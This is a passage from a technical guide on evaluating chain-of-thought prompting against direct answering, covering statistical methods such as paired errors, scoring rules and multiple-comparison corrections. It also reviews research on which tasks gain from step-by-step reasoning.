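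Results are also unclear when an experiment leaves out a combination of conditions. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 122 questions using three versions of the prompt, one with tags for reasoning and answer, one with only an answer tag, and one in plain text. Dropping the reasoning section changed the answer to most questions, and reasoning is the likely cause because both of those prompts use tags. With the plain-text prompt, the program had to take the last line of the output instead of a tagged answer, so format and extraction changed together and their effects can't be separated.

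An experiment that tests every combination of settings can still have too few questions. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) tested every combination of two prompts, built-in reasoning on or off, and four temperatures (settings for how random the output is). Each of the 16 combinations was tested once on each of only 39 problems, for 624 tests in total. At an accuracy near 50%, each combination's score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 8 percentage points.

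The evaluator should choose the prompt wordings using questions outside the test set, with equal effort for the direct and CoT prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, describes tuning on the test questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Here that split would leave only 100 to 150 test questions per family and roughly double the standard errors. The guidance also notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than its share, so tuning on a few dozen extra questions would be better.

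### Split the raw difference

These arithmetic results are invented and averaged over the four wordings. The evaluator extracted the answer from every output twice, once with a pattern rule and once with a second model call checked by hand.

| Prompt | Pattern rule | Checked second call |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, fixed final line | 60% | 61% |
| Direct, open format | 52% | 60% |
| Chain-of-thought, fixed final line | 66% | 69% |
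| Chain-of-thought, open format | 54% | 71% |

An evaluator who compared only the direct prompt with a fixed line and the CoT prompt with an open format, using the pattern rule, would report a loss of 6 points. The full table splits that loss into three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 69 − 61 | +8 |
| Format | 71 − 69 | +2 |
| Reading | (54 − 71) − (60 − 61) | −16 |
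| Raw difference | 54 − 60 | −6 |

Reasoning helps, and the apparent loss comes from errors in extracting answers, as the formula for imperfect extraction predicts. If both prompts had included the fixed line, scoring with the pattern rule would still have captured most of the gain (66 − 60 = +6).

The split depends slightly on the order of the subtractions. With the open format, reasoning adds 71 − 60 = 11 points instead of 8, and with reasoning off, opening the format lowers the score by 1 point instead of raising it by 2. Reasoning and format interact, so the effect of one depends on the other. The evaluator should report both reasoning effects, because their average, 9.5 points, is not the effect in either format.

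### Define the task families before the run

A question's family should depend only on the question. The evaluator writes a definition, such as "the answer requires at least one calculation with numbers given in the question", and two people apply it independently before any model answers the questions. A judge model can also do the labelling if it sees only the questions. Questions that need both recall and calculation should have their own family.

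Labelling questions by the model's response can make chain-of-thought (CoT) seem to help on one type of question and harm on another when all the questions are of the same type. For example, a model might answer 65% of 200 similar word problems correctly when asked directly. With CoT, it finds a usable equation for 100 of them and gets 90 right. It writes only prose for the other 100 and gets 50 right. If the direct score is 65% in both halves, CoT seems to add 25 percentage points for responses with equations and subtract 15 for the rest, because the split sorts questions by whether the reasoning went well. Sprague and colleagues' division of questions by an equals sign carries some of this risk because it also counts signs in the response.

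Each task family should contain several datasets, because any one dataset has its own style, errors and answer format. If all the arithmetic questions require a number and all the recall questions have four options, a difference between the families could come from the answer format. The evaluator can convert one set of questions to the other's format, or run both families in both formats.

Difficulty is harder to match. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of a report by the US standards institute NIST, describes an analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Scores from other models are a better guide. The tested model's own direct answers are a poor guide, because a question it missed by bad luck will tend to look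 easier on the next attempt, whatever the prompt. If the experiment keeps only the questions the model got wrong when answering directly, the direct score is 0% and the measured CoT effect can't be negative.

### Leave room to rise and fall

Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues (2024) tested ten prompts on six models and six datasets in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*. GPT-4 averaged 98% on WorldTree v2, a set of elementary science questions. A prompt can add only about 2 points to that score but can take away many more, so a family of easy questions will tend to show losses. Google's Flan-T5 scored 22% on the medical exam questions of MedQA, where guessing among five options would give 20%. A model scoring near chance has little accuracy to lose, and a zero effect there doesn't show that reasoning is useless for medical questions.

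The chance level also changes the size of an effect. If a model can solve a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

Raising $k$ by 10 points raises accuracy by 10 points on free-answer questions, 7.5 with four options and only 5 on yes-or-no questions. Solving the formula for $k$ gives a score corrected for guessing:

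$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

Hebenstreit and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar correction for chance. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 85% on both CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, but its corrected scores were 0.82 on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and 0.69 on StrategyQA, which has two. Within a dataset, the correction changes the size of a CoT effect but not its sign, and it cannot remove a ceiling effect.

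### Count the questions that changed

Because both conditions use the same questions, most of the information lies in the questions on which they disagree. Among $n$ questions, let $b$ be the number the model gets right only when answering directly, and $c$ the number it gets right only with chain-of-thought. The difference in score is then −1 on $b$ questions, +1 on $c$ and 0 on the rest, so

$$\text{effect} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}\,}$$

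This is the paired standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing models or prompts, apart from a negligible correction of $n-1$ for $n$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the effect. For the two families, with one run of each prompt:

| Family | $n$ | Right only directly ($b$) | Right only with CoT ($c$) | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
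|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 500 | 40 | 65 | +5.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 to +9.0 |
| Factual recall | 500 | 60 | 35 | −5.0 | 1.9 | −8.8 to −1.2 |

For arithmetic, $b+c = 105$ and $(c-b)^2/n = 25^2/500 = 1.25$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{103.75}/500$, or 2.0 points. If the accuracies were 60% and 65%, an analysis that ignored the pairing would give a standard error of 3.1 points and would not clearly distinguish the same gain from noise.

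These formulas assume a fairly large sample. Bowyer and colleagues have shown that the usual intervals fail on small benchmarks (cited in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026). When $b+c$ is below about 25, an exact test is safer. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split the $b+c$ changed questions at least as unevenly as the model did.

### Test the difference between families

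The families contain different questions, so their errors are independent and the unpaired formula applies to the difference between the two effects:

$$5.0-(-5.0) = 10.0, \qquad \sqrt{2.0^2+1.9^2} \approx 2.8$$

The difference is 3.6 standard errors from zero, far more than chance would usually produce.

Many papers skip this test and instead report that an effect is significant in one family but not in another, which does not show that the effects differ. If two effects are +5.0 and +3.0, each with a standard error of 2.0, only the first is significant at the usual threshold, but they differ by just 2.0 points with a standard error of 2.8. Comparing significance can also miss a difference. Effects of +3.5 and −3.5 with the same standard errors are both insignificant, yet they differ by 7.0 points, which is significant.

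A reversal is a stronger claim than a difference because it requires good evidence that one effect is above zero and the other is below it, as in the table. If the effects were +12 and −0.5, chain-of-thought would clearly help more in the first family, but there would not be enough evidence to say that it harms in the second.

Such patterns appear easily in small samples, as Hebenstreit and colleagues' results show. Averaged over models, one step-by-step prompt scored 0.74 on OpenBookQA, against 0.61 for a prompt that begins by rephrasing the question, but 0.32 on StrategyQA, against 0.42. They suggest that rephrasing helps with StrategyQA's ambiguous questions. But each dataset contributed only 33 questions, and their power analysis, which estimates the sample a test needs, covered all 198 together. The 95% intervals overlap on both datasets, so the pattern is tentative. Their "direct" baseline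 contained no instruction, so it was really a default prompt.

With many prompts and runs, a mixed model can analyse everything at once. This is a regression that allows for differences between individual questions. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark of medical emergencies, used one for a design with three prompts and three forms of wording. A version for the present experiment, in the notation of the statistics language R, is:

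`correct ~ reasoning * family * format + (1 + reasoning | question) + (1 + reasoning | wording) + (1 + reasoning | dataset)`

The asterisks add interactions to the model, including the one between reasoning and family. The bracketed terms give each question, wording and dataset its own baseline and its own CoT effect. Without the question term, the analysis loses the precision gained from pairing. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, omitted this term in a first attempt. Adding it cut the standard error of a comparison from 1.57 points to 1.30, close to the paired value of 1.28.

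For right-or-wrong scores, these models usually work in odds. A rise from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 90% to 95%, but it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.5, compared with 2.1. How two gains compare may therefore depend on the scale. If accuracy rises on one task and falls on another, though, the odds do the same, because they always move in the same direction as accuracy.

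### Wordings and datasets are samples too

If 500 questions are each tested in four wordings, the evaluator should average each question's scores over the wordings, take the difference between conditions, and calculate the standard error from the 500 differences, because the 2,000 observations are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, keeping their paraphrases together. Questions that share a passage or are translations of each other should also be grouped. In Miller's tests, grouping them made the standard error 1.9 times as large on the multilingual benchmark MGSM and 3 times as large on the reading benchmark DROP.

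This protects against counting questions twice, but it still treats the four wordings as the only ones of interest. If their CoT effects are +9, +6, +4 and +1 points, the average is +5, with a standard error across wordings of 1.7. Adding questions won't reduce that part of the uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds that ignoring variation from prompt phrasing and the choice of judge made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications. With more data, the usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often, because they narrowed around an estimate specific to one setup.

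Datasets matter even more when the claim is about a whole task family. Suppose the recall questions come from three datasets of about equal size, with CoT effects of −12, −3 and 0 points. The average is still −5, but the standard error across datasets is 3.6. With only three datasets, the 95% interval runs from about −20 to +10. The evaluator has good evidence of a loss on questions like those in this mixture, but little evidence about factual recall in general, because one dataset may be responsible for the whole result.

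### How many runs, and how many questions?

Models give different answers to the same question on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from sampling a particular set of questions. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise. The spread between repeated scores on a fixed benchmark leaves out data noise, so it is the wrong error bar for a claim about a task type.

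Repeating each question helps more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single model's score. For single models on a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs on the same question. With correlations that high, even unlimited runs would cut the standard error of one model's score by only 3% to 23%, because most of the uncertainty comes from some questions being harder than others. A paired comparison cancels much of that uncertainty, so variation between runs makes up a larger share of what remains. Wang estimates that for two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing or averaging over runs, 8 with either one and 2 to 4 with both.

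Miller's formula gives the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% threshold:

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_c^2+\sigma_d^2)/K}{n}}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true CoT effect across questions, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ are the average run-to-run variances with chain-of-thought and direct answering, and $K$ is the number of runs. With plausible values and 198 questions (the size of GPQA Diamond), Miller finds that increasing $K$ from 1 to 10 lowers $\delta$ from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6, and reducing it further would require more questions.

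In the running example, a single run with 500 questions per family can reliably detect an effect of about 5.7 points within one family, but a difference between families must be about 7.9 points to be detected as reliably. Detecting a 5-point difference would take around 1,240 questions per family. Studies sized to detect a single effect are therefore often too small to compare task types.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. Doing so can change the average score, and it can turn run-to-run variation that averaging would remove into fixed differences between questions that remain after averaging. According to the international guidance, outputs can vary even at zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests.

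### The scoring rule can reverse the sign

With repeated runs, the evaluator must also choose what counts as success. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the evaluator runs each question 25 times. With direct answering, the model gets each easy question right on 100% of runs and each hard one on 20%, compared with 97% and 45% with chain-of-thought.

| Scoring rule | Direct | Chain-of-thought | CoT effect |
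|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 71% | +11 |
| Right in most runs (at least 13) | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| Right in at least 90% of runs (23) | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Right in all 25 runs | 50% | 23% | −27 |

The last row follows from multiplying probabilities. An easy question with a 97% chance of being answered correctly in each run has a $0.97^{25} \approx 47\%$ chance of being answered correctly in all 25, and half of the questions are easy. Hard questions are almost never answered correctly in all 25 runs under either prompt. In the Wharton tests of step-by-step prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash also had higher average accuracy with these prompts but got fewer questions right every time.

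All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. Average accuracy suits a user who asks once, while the majority rule suits a product that asks several times and takes a vote. The strict rule suits work where a single failure does serious harm, but its score depends on the number of runs. With 5 runs instead of 25, the chain-of-thought score in the last row would be about 44%. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran each question 100 times and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mostly did little better than guessing when every answer had to be right. An evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and apply it to every family. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers a statistical method that estimates repeated-run scores from 5 trials per task and closely matches results from 80.

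### Many comparisons produce some false ones

A study with ten task families, three models and two formats tests 60 CoT effects. If none were real, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference among the six pairs in 19% of simulations. With six real models on MMLU-Pro, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 3 after.

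The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. If arithmetic and recall in the running example were two of ten families, Bonferroni's correction would require each effect to have a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) below 0.005. Their p-values are 0.014 and 0.010, so neither passes. The difference between the two effects has a p-value of 0.0004, which passes even after correction for all 45 pairs of families. The evaluator could then say that the effect of chain-of-thought differs between the two families, but not yet that it helps one and harms the other.

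In another Wharton study, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared a baseline with eight threats, tips and similar additions on five models, without correcting for multiple comparisons. That makes 40 comparisons per benchmark, about two of which would be significant by chance alone. They found 5 significant differences on GPQA Diamond and 10 on a set of MMLU-Pro questions. Some of these effects were real, since one prompt contained an email that two Gemini models answered instead of the question. But telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that the question was important for the user's career changed its GPQA score by 4.0 points with a p-value of 0.002, which would miss the Bonferroni threshold for 40 tests.

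Results for single questions need even more caution. The same study reports gains of up to 36 points on individual GPQA questions. With 25 runs per prompt, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 14 points on a question the model gets right half the time, so the largest of 198 such differences could easily reach 36 by luck. The earlier Wharton study found differences of up to 60 points between "please" and "I order" on individual questions, with 100 runs per prompt. Those are too large to be luck, but they balanced out over the whole benchmark.

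Choosing one primary test in advance, such as the difference between two named families, reduces the need to correct for multiple comparisons. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main tests as a group, including one for an interaction, and labels the rest exploratory. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired, clustered and corrected comparisons.

A finding of no effect needs its own test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes in advance the range of differences that count as negligible. If an evaluator set that range at ±3 points, an estimated effect of exactly zero with a standard error of 2.0 wouldn't be enough to show that the effect is negligible, because its 90% interval would extend beyond the range on both sides. The paper also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be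 noise, and includes known effects that the method should detect. A CoT study can do the same by running the direct prompt twice and including a task such as long multiplication, where steps should clearly help.

### What to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 that covers the whole process from choosing benchmarks to reporting results. For a comparison of chain-of-thought with direct answering, readers need at least:

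- the full prompts, the model version and provider, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the token limit
- the definition of each task family, who applied it and when, and the datasets and number of questions in each
- accuracy in both conditions with the chance level, for every dataset
- $b$, $c$, the CoT effect and its interval, for every family and wording
- the difference between families with its own interval
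- the results under each extractor, with unparsed and cut-off outputs counted separately for each condition
- the result of the treatment check
- the number of runs and the rule for combining them
- the number of comparisons, the correction, and which tests the evaluator fixed in advance
- the stored outputs, so that others can score them again

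## On which tasks does step-by-step reasoning help?

Sprague and colleagues' 2025 ICLR paper is still the main study of where prompted chain-of-thought helps. It combines a survey of earlier papers with new tests of 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gains are large in mathematics, moderate in formal logic and other rule-based tasks, and small or absent almost everywhere else. Accounting for errors in extracting the models' answers changes several individual results but not this pattern.

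### What earlier papers reported

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without chain-of-thought, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. They sorted the tasks into 14 categories using the task descriptions rather than the models' scores, so the sorting could not create a difference between categories.

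The mean gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks (such as tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On the other tasks, mean accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

These averages depend on the prompts, token limits and extraction rules of 110 different papers. When a paper had tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues used the best score in each condition. Papers that use chain-of-thought probably try more versions of the CoT prompt than of the direct one, which would inflate the gain. Even the 0.7-point difference in the last group may therefore be too high.

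Some tasks outside the three leading categories also gained a lot, but several of them contain hidden calculation or logic. Navigate, from BIG-Bench Hard, is classified as spatial reasoning, although the model mostly has to count steps. A few cases don't fit this explanation, including a proprietary test of dialogue evaluation.

### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

In their own tests, Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. A commonsense question, such as where on a river someone could fill a cup just by holding it upright, doesn't translate this way. Many tasks lie in between, such as the murder mysteries in the MuSR dataset. The murderer is whoever had a motive, a means and an opportunity, but the model needs common sense to find those in the story.

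These are the average zero-shot results over the 14 models:

| Category | Examples | Direct | Chain-of-thought | CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, reading comprehension | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | ARC, MMLU, MMLU-Pro | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Symbolic | Formal logic, BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
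| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |

Direct answering left 42 points of room for improvement on soft reasoning, and chain-of-thought gained only 2 of them, so direct scores near the ceiling don't explain the small effects.

The mathematics figure is probably too low. It averages four datasets, including GPQA, where every model scored between 18% and 28% in both conditions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The highest GPQA score went to Llama 2 7B, the weakest model. These scores can't show whether reasoning helps. An error in matching the options to the answer key could have produced them, and the Wharton tests did find gains on GPQA Diamond. Without GPQA, the average gain is about 37 points, ranging from 28 on MATH to 52 on GSM8K.

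A symbolic task may also gain little from chain-of-thought because the models are too weak to carry out the steps. The logic games from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, involve problems such as scheduling talks according to a list of rules. A solver could handle them, although Sprague and colleagues classify them as soft reasoning. Chain-of-thought raised average accuracy on these games only from 25.9% to 28.0%, while guessing would give 20%.

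Chain-of-thought sometimes lowers scores because the task instructions are unclear. On the part of MuSR that asks the model to assign people to jobs, it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 6.4 points when the prompt had no solved example. When the prompts with and without chain-of-thought each included one solved example, it raised the score by 35.6 points, from 54.4% to 90.0%. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the example clarifies the final step of the task, which is hard to follow from the instructions alone. They treat this as an exception, since solved examples hardly changed which of the other datasets benefited from chain-of-thought. They also tried four zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and got similar average scores.

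Most of the datasets outside mathematics are multiple-choice, but results from two that are not suggest that this format isn't hiding a benefit from CoT. MuSiQue, which requires short answers that combine several facts, showed no overall gain. BiGGen Bench requires free-form responses. With the CoT prompt, the model planned its response first, and a judge model scored the response without seeing the plan. The average gain was slight, but individual models ranged from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 12, so planning first may suit some models much better than others.

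### Could extraction errors explain the pattern?

Sprague and colleagues' records of where the answer appeared show that the two prompts mostly worked as intended. With the direct prompt, the answer started within the first 70 characters on average for every model and dataset, leaving little room for reasoning before it. With the CoT prompt, it started between about 150 and 2,700 characters in. The low end, only a sentence or two, comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro on commonsense questions, so the comparison there tests very little reasoning.

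Up to about 15% of outputs still went unparsed in some cases, which is more than most of the effects outside mathematics. The last column below recalculates four effects with unparsed outputs dropped, assuming that the original scores counted them as wrong:

| Model and dataset | CoT effect | Unparsed, direct | Unparsed, CoT | Effect without unparsed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ARC-Challenge | +10.7 | 10.0% | 0.0% | +1.5 |
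| Qwen 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | +8.6 | 10.7% | 0.7% | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, StrategyQA | +7.3 | 11.7% | 0.3% | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | +6.8 | 1.0% | 13.1% | +13.2 |

Dropping outputs introduces its own bias, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests that the apparent gains in the first three rows come mostly from direct answers that couldn't be parsed, and that the measured gain in the fourth row is an underestimate. Parsing errors of this size can't explain the results in mathematics. Claude 3 Haiku gained 66.5 points on GSM8K, with 12.7% of its direct answers unparsed. If all of those had been correct, the gain would still be about 54 points.

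Sprague and colleagues tested which gains outside mathematics and symbolic tasks were more than chance. They used paired bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the questions and recalculates the difference. They ran 14 models on 13 datasets and applied Bonferroni's correction, which set the threshold at p < 0.00027. Of the 182 comparisons, 59 showed a significant gain. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 26 of these, and StrategyQA showed a significant gain for ten models. StrategyQA's questions are designed to need several steps, so a gain there isn't surprising.

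The threshold is very strict, so the other 123 comparisons do not show that the prompt had no effect. If the prompt changed the result on 30 of 300 questions, a gain would have to reach about 6.6 points to pass.

### Does the MMLU gain come from equations?

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its average could hide large gains in a few of them. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. They report that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the total gain. That figure is close to the top of a wide range:

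| Model | Total gain, points | From questions with "=" | From the rest | Share from "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 94.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 100.0% |

The median over all 14 models is about 62%. On MMLU-Pro, which has far more calculation questions, it is about 89%.

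Because the split also uses the response, it partly sorts questions by how well the reasoning went. This makes the exact shares unreliable, as well as the conclusion that everything without an equals sign gains almost nothing, since that group may include calculation questions on which the model never wrote an equation. Users also can't apply the rule to decide in advance whether to ask for steps, because it requires the finished response.

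The whole contrast is much harder to explain this way. About 10% of GPT-4o's questions fall in the "=" group and they contribute 2.4 points to the overall gain, so chain-of-thought prompting raises accuracy by about 23 points within that group, compared with 2 points in the rest. GPT-4o scored 83% on MMLU when answering directly. If it scored the same on the "=" questions, even perfect chain-of-thought answers could gain only 17 points on them. Direct answering must therefore be unusually weak on these questions, however the split affects the chain-of-thought scores.

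Results grouped by subject support the same conclusion, and the subject labels existed before any model answered. With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% on MMLU's elementary mathematics and from 39.6% to 71.5% on its high-school mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, business was among the subjects that gained most, and Sprague and colleagues found that its questions often involve calculation. Their list of top subjects also includes medical genetics for Llama 3.1 70B, but the rise there, from 93% to 97% on 100 questions, is only four more correct answers.

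### Planning and execution

To solve a word problem, a model has to at least turn the story into a calculation and then carry the calculation out. Sprague and colleagues call these steps planning and execution, and they used five settings to separate them. In one of their examples, Courtney counted 48 people at an event, Kelly called this an overstatement of 20%, and the task is to find the true number if Kelly is right.

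| Setting | What happens |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model writes "40" |
| Chain-of-thought | The model reasons in words and numbers, then answers |
| Plan + direct | The model writes a short program, such as `people = 48 / 1.2`, then states the result at once |
| Plan + chain-of-thought | The model writes the program, then works through it step by step |
| Plan + tool | The model writes the program, and a computer runs it |

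For logic problems, the plan is a set of formal statements and the tool is the theorem prover Z3. These are GPT-4o mini's scores with few-shot prompts. GSM8K-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones, and ContextHub and FOLIO test formal logic in ordinary language.

| Setting | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (easier deductive set) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
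| Chain-of-thought | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan + direct | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan + chain-of-thought | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan + tool | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought mainly helps with execution, a conclusion better supported for arithmetic than for logic. The best evidence is from GSM8K, where having a plan adds only 6.5 points to the direct score and working through it adds another 52.7. On the logic benchmark ContextHub, the plan adds 11.9 points and working through it adds 7.0. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark, the plan adds 32.8 points and working through it adds 9.0. But that model's direct score of 23.0% was below the 33% expected from guessing, so the plan may partly have corrected a bias toward one answer.

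Sprague and colleagues also conclude that a solver usually executes a plan better than chain-of-thought does. Across five datasets and four models, the solver scored higher in 12 of 20 comparisons. It scored higher with all four models on GSM8K-Hard, where the models fail at long multiplications, but with only one on ordinary GSM8K, where they already do the sums well, and with none on FOLIO. Between 17% and 47% of the formal plans for FOLIO failed to run, and the researchers replaced each failure with a random guess. A solver is therefore the better choice when the calculation is hard and the model can write a valid plan.

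### Why written steps help with calculation

Language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A layer can build on the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can do before it writes the next token. Suppose a model must find the final order of five cups after hundreds of swaps. It can combine the swaps in pairs, then repeatedly combine the results, but a longer list of swaps needs more rounds, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the question.

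Writing out the steps removes this limit. The model can write down the current order after each swap. That text becomes part of its input, so it can use every layer again to work out the next swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this adds. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems that suit highly parallel computation. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the question's length, it can do only slightly more. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which is enough for the cups example. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

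Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer that writes $T$ steps can solve any problem that a circuit of about $T$ logic gates can solve. Roughly, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks such as combining permutations, and the written steps raised accuracy most in networks with few layers.

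These theorems fit the pattern in the benchmarks, since recalling where people buy magazines doesn't require a long series of dependent operations. But they only describe what some setting of the network's weights could compute as questions grow without limit. They don't show that training will find those weights, and they don't explain why models fail at short problems. GSM8K problems typically take only a handful of operations, far fewer than the number of layers in a large model, yet GPT-4o mini answered only a third of them correctly without writing out steps. Models more likely fail because they learn to do arithmetic in writing, from texts that show the working, and don't learn to do several operations reliably inside the network.

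### Steps in worked examples

Serial computation explains why a model benefits from writing steps, and a second account explains why it might benefit from seeing them in a few-shot prompt. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) treats a problem as a Markov chain that starts in some state and takes $T$ steps. The probabilities for each next state depend only on the current one, and the correct answer is the most probable final state. The model learns by counting which states followed which in $n$ worked examples. Direct examples show only the first and last states, while CoT examples also show every state in between.

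The number of examples needed depends on the margin $\Delta$, the gap in probability between the most likely next state and the runner-up. With $k$ states, and leaving out terms for the allowed chance of error and for how often each state appears, the results are

$$n_{\text{direct}} \propto \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{whole}}^2}, \qquad n_{\text{same rule}} \propto \frac{\log k}{T\,\Delta_{\text{step}}^2}, \qquad n_{\text{different rules}} \propto \frac{\log (Tk)}{\Delta_{\text{step}}^2}$$

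If every step follows the same rule, each CoT example gives $T$ observations of that rule, so the model needs fewer examples. If the steps follow different rules, the model has to learn each one separately.

Noise matters too because it accumulates over steps. Suppose there are two states and a rule that keeps the current state with probability 0.8. The margin for one step is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After two steps, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32, so the margin is 0.36. Direct examples then need $(0.6/0.36)^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many observations, or 5.6 times as many examples, since each CoT example contains two observations. If the rule keeps the state with probability only 0.6, the margins are 0.2 and 0.04, and direct prompting needs 50 times as many examples. The theory therefore predicts that steps help most when they share a rule and when they are noisy. When the steps follow different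 rules, the margin for the whole problem can be larger than the smallest margin for a single step, and direct examples may then work better.

Wang and colleagues tested chain-of-thought on invented two-step tasks with DeepSeek-Math-7B. One rule, for example, added 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtracted 2. With between 8 and 60 examples, chain-of-thought helped more when both steps used the same rule, and its advantage grew with noise. With different rules, it sometimes didn't help. Two more realistic tests also showed larger gains with a shared rule. One used repeated addition that wraps around like a clock. In the other, Llama 3 8B received a list of facts and had to find, for example, the third-largest city in the second-largest state. Cities and states were both ranked by population, both by area, or one by each.

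These results support both predictions, but the tests that set the number of steps used only two, so they can't show whether the advantage grows in proportion to $T$. Wang and colleagues call a shared rule the key to whether chain-of-thought works. That seems too strong for real benchmarks, because GSM8K problems mix addition, multiplication and percentages, yet show some of the largest gains of any benchmark. The account also doesn't cover zero-shot prompting, which has no examples to count.

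### Long chains of exact steps

Writing out steps lets a model do long calculations in principle, but one mistake can spoil every step after it. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on puzzles solved by a series of moves that turns one arrangement into another. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of moves that solves it. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and under 10% beyond depth 50. Accuracy across the models fell to half at depths between 19 and 31.

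Guo and colleagues argue that each step is riskier than the one before. In their model, the chance of a mistake at step $d$ is

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

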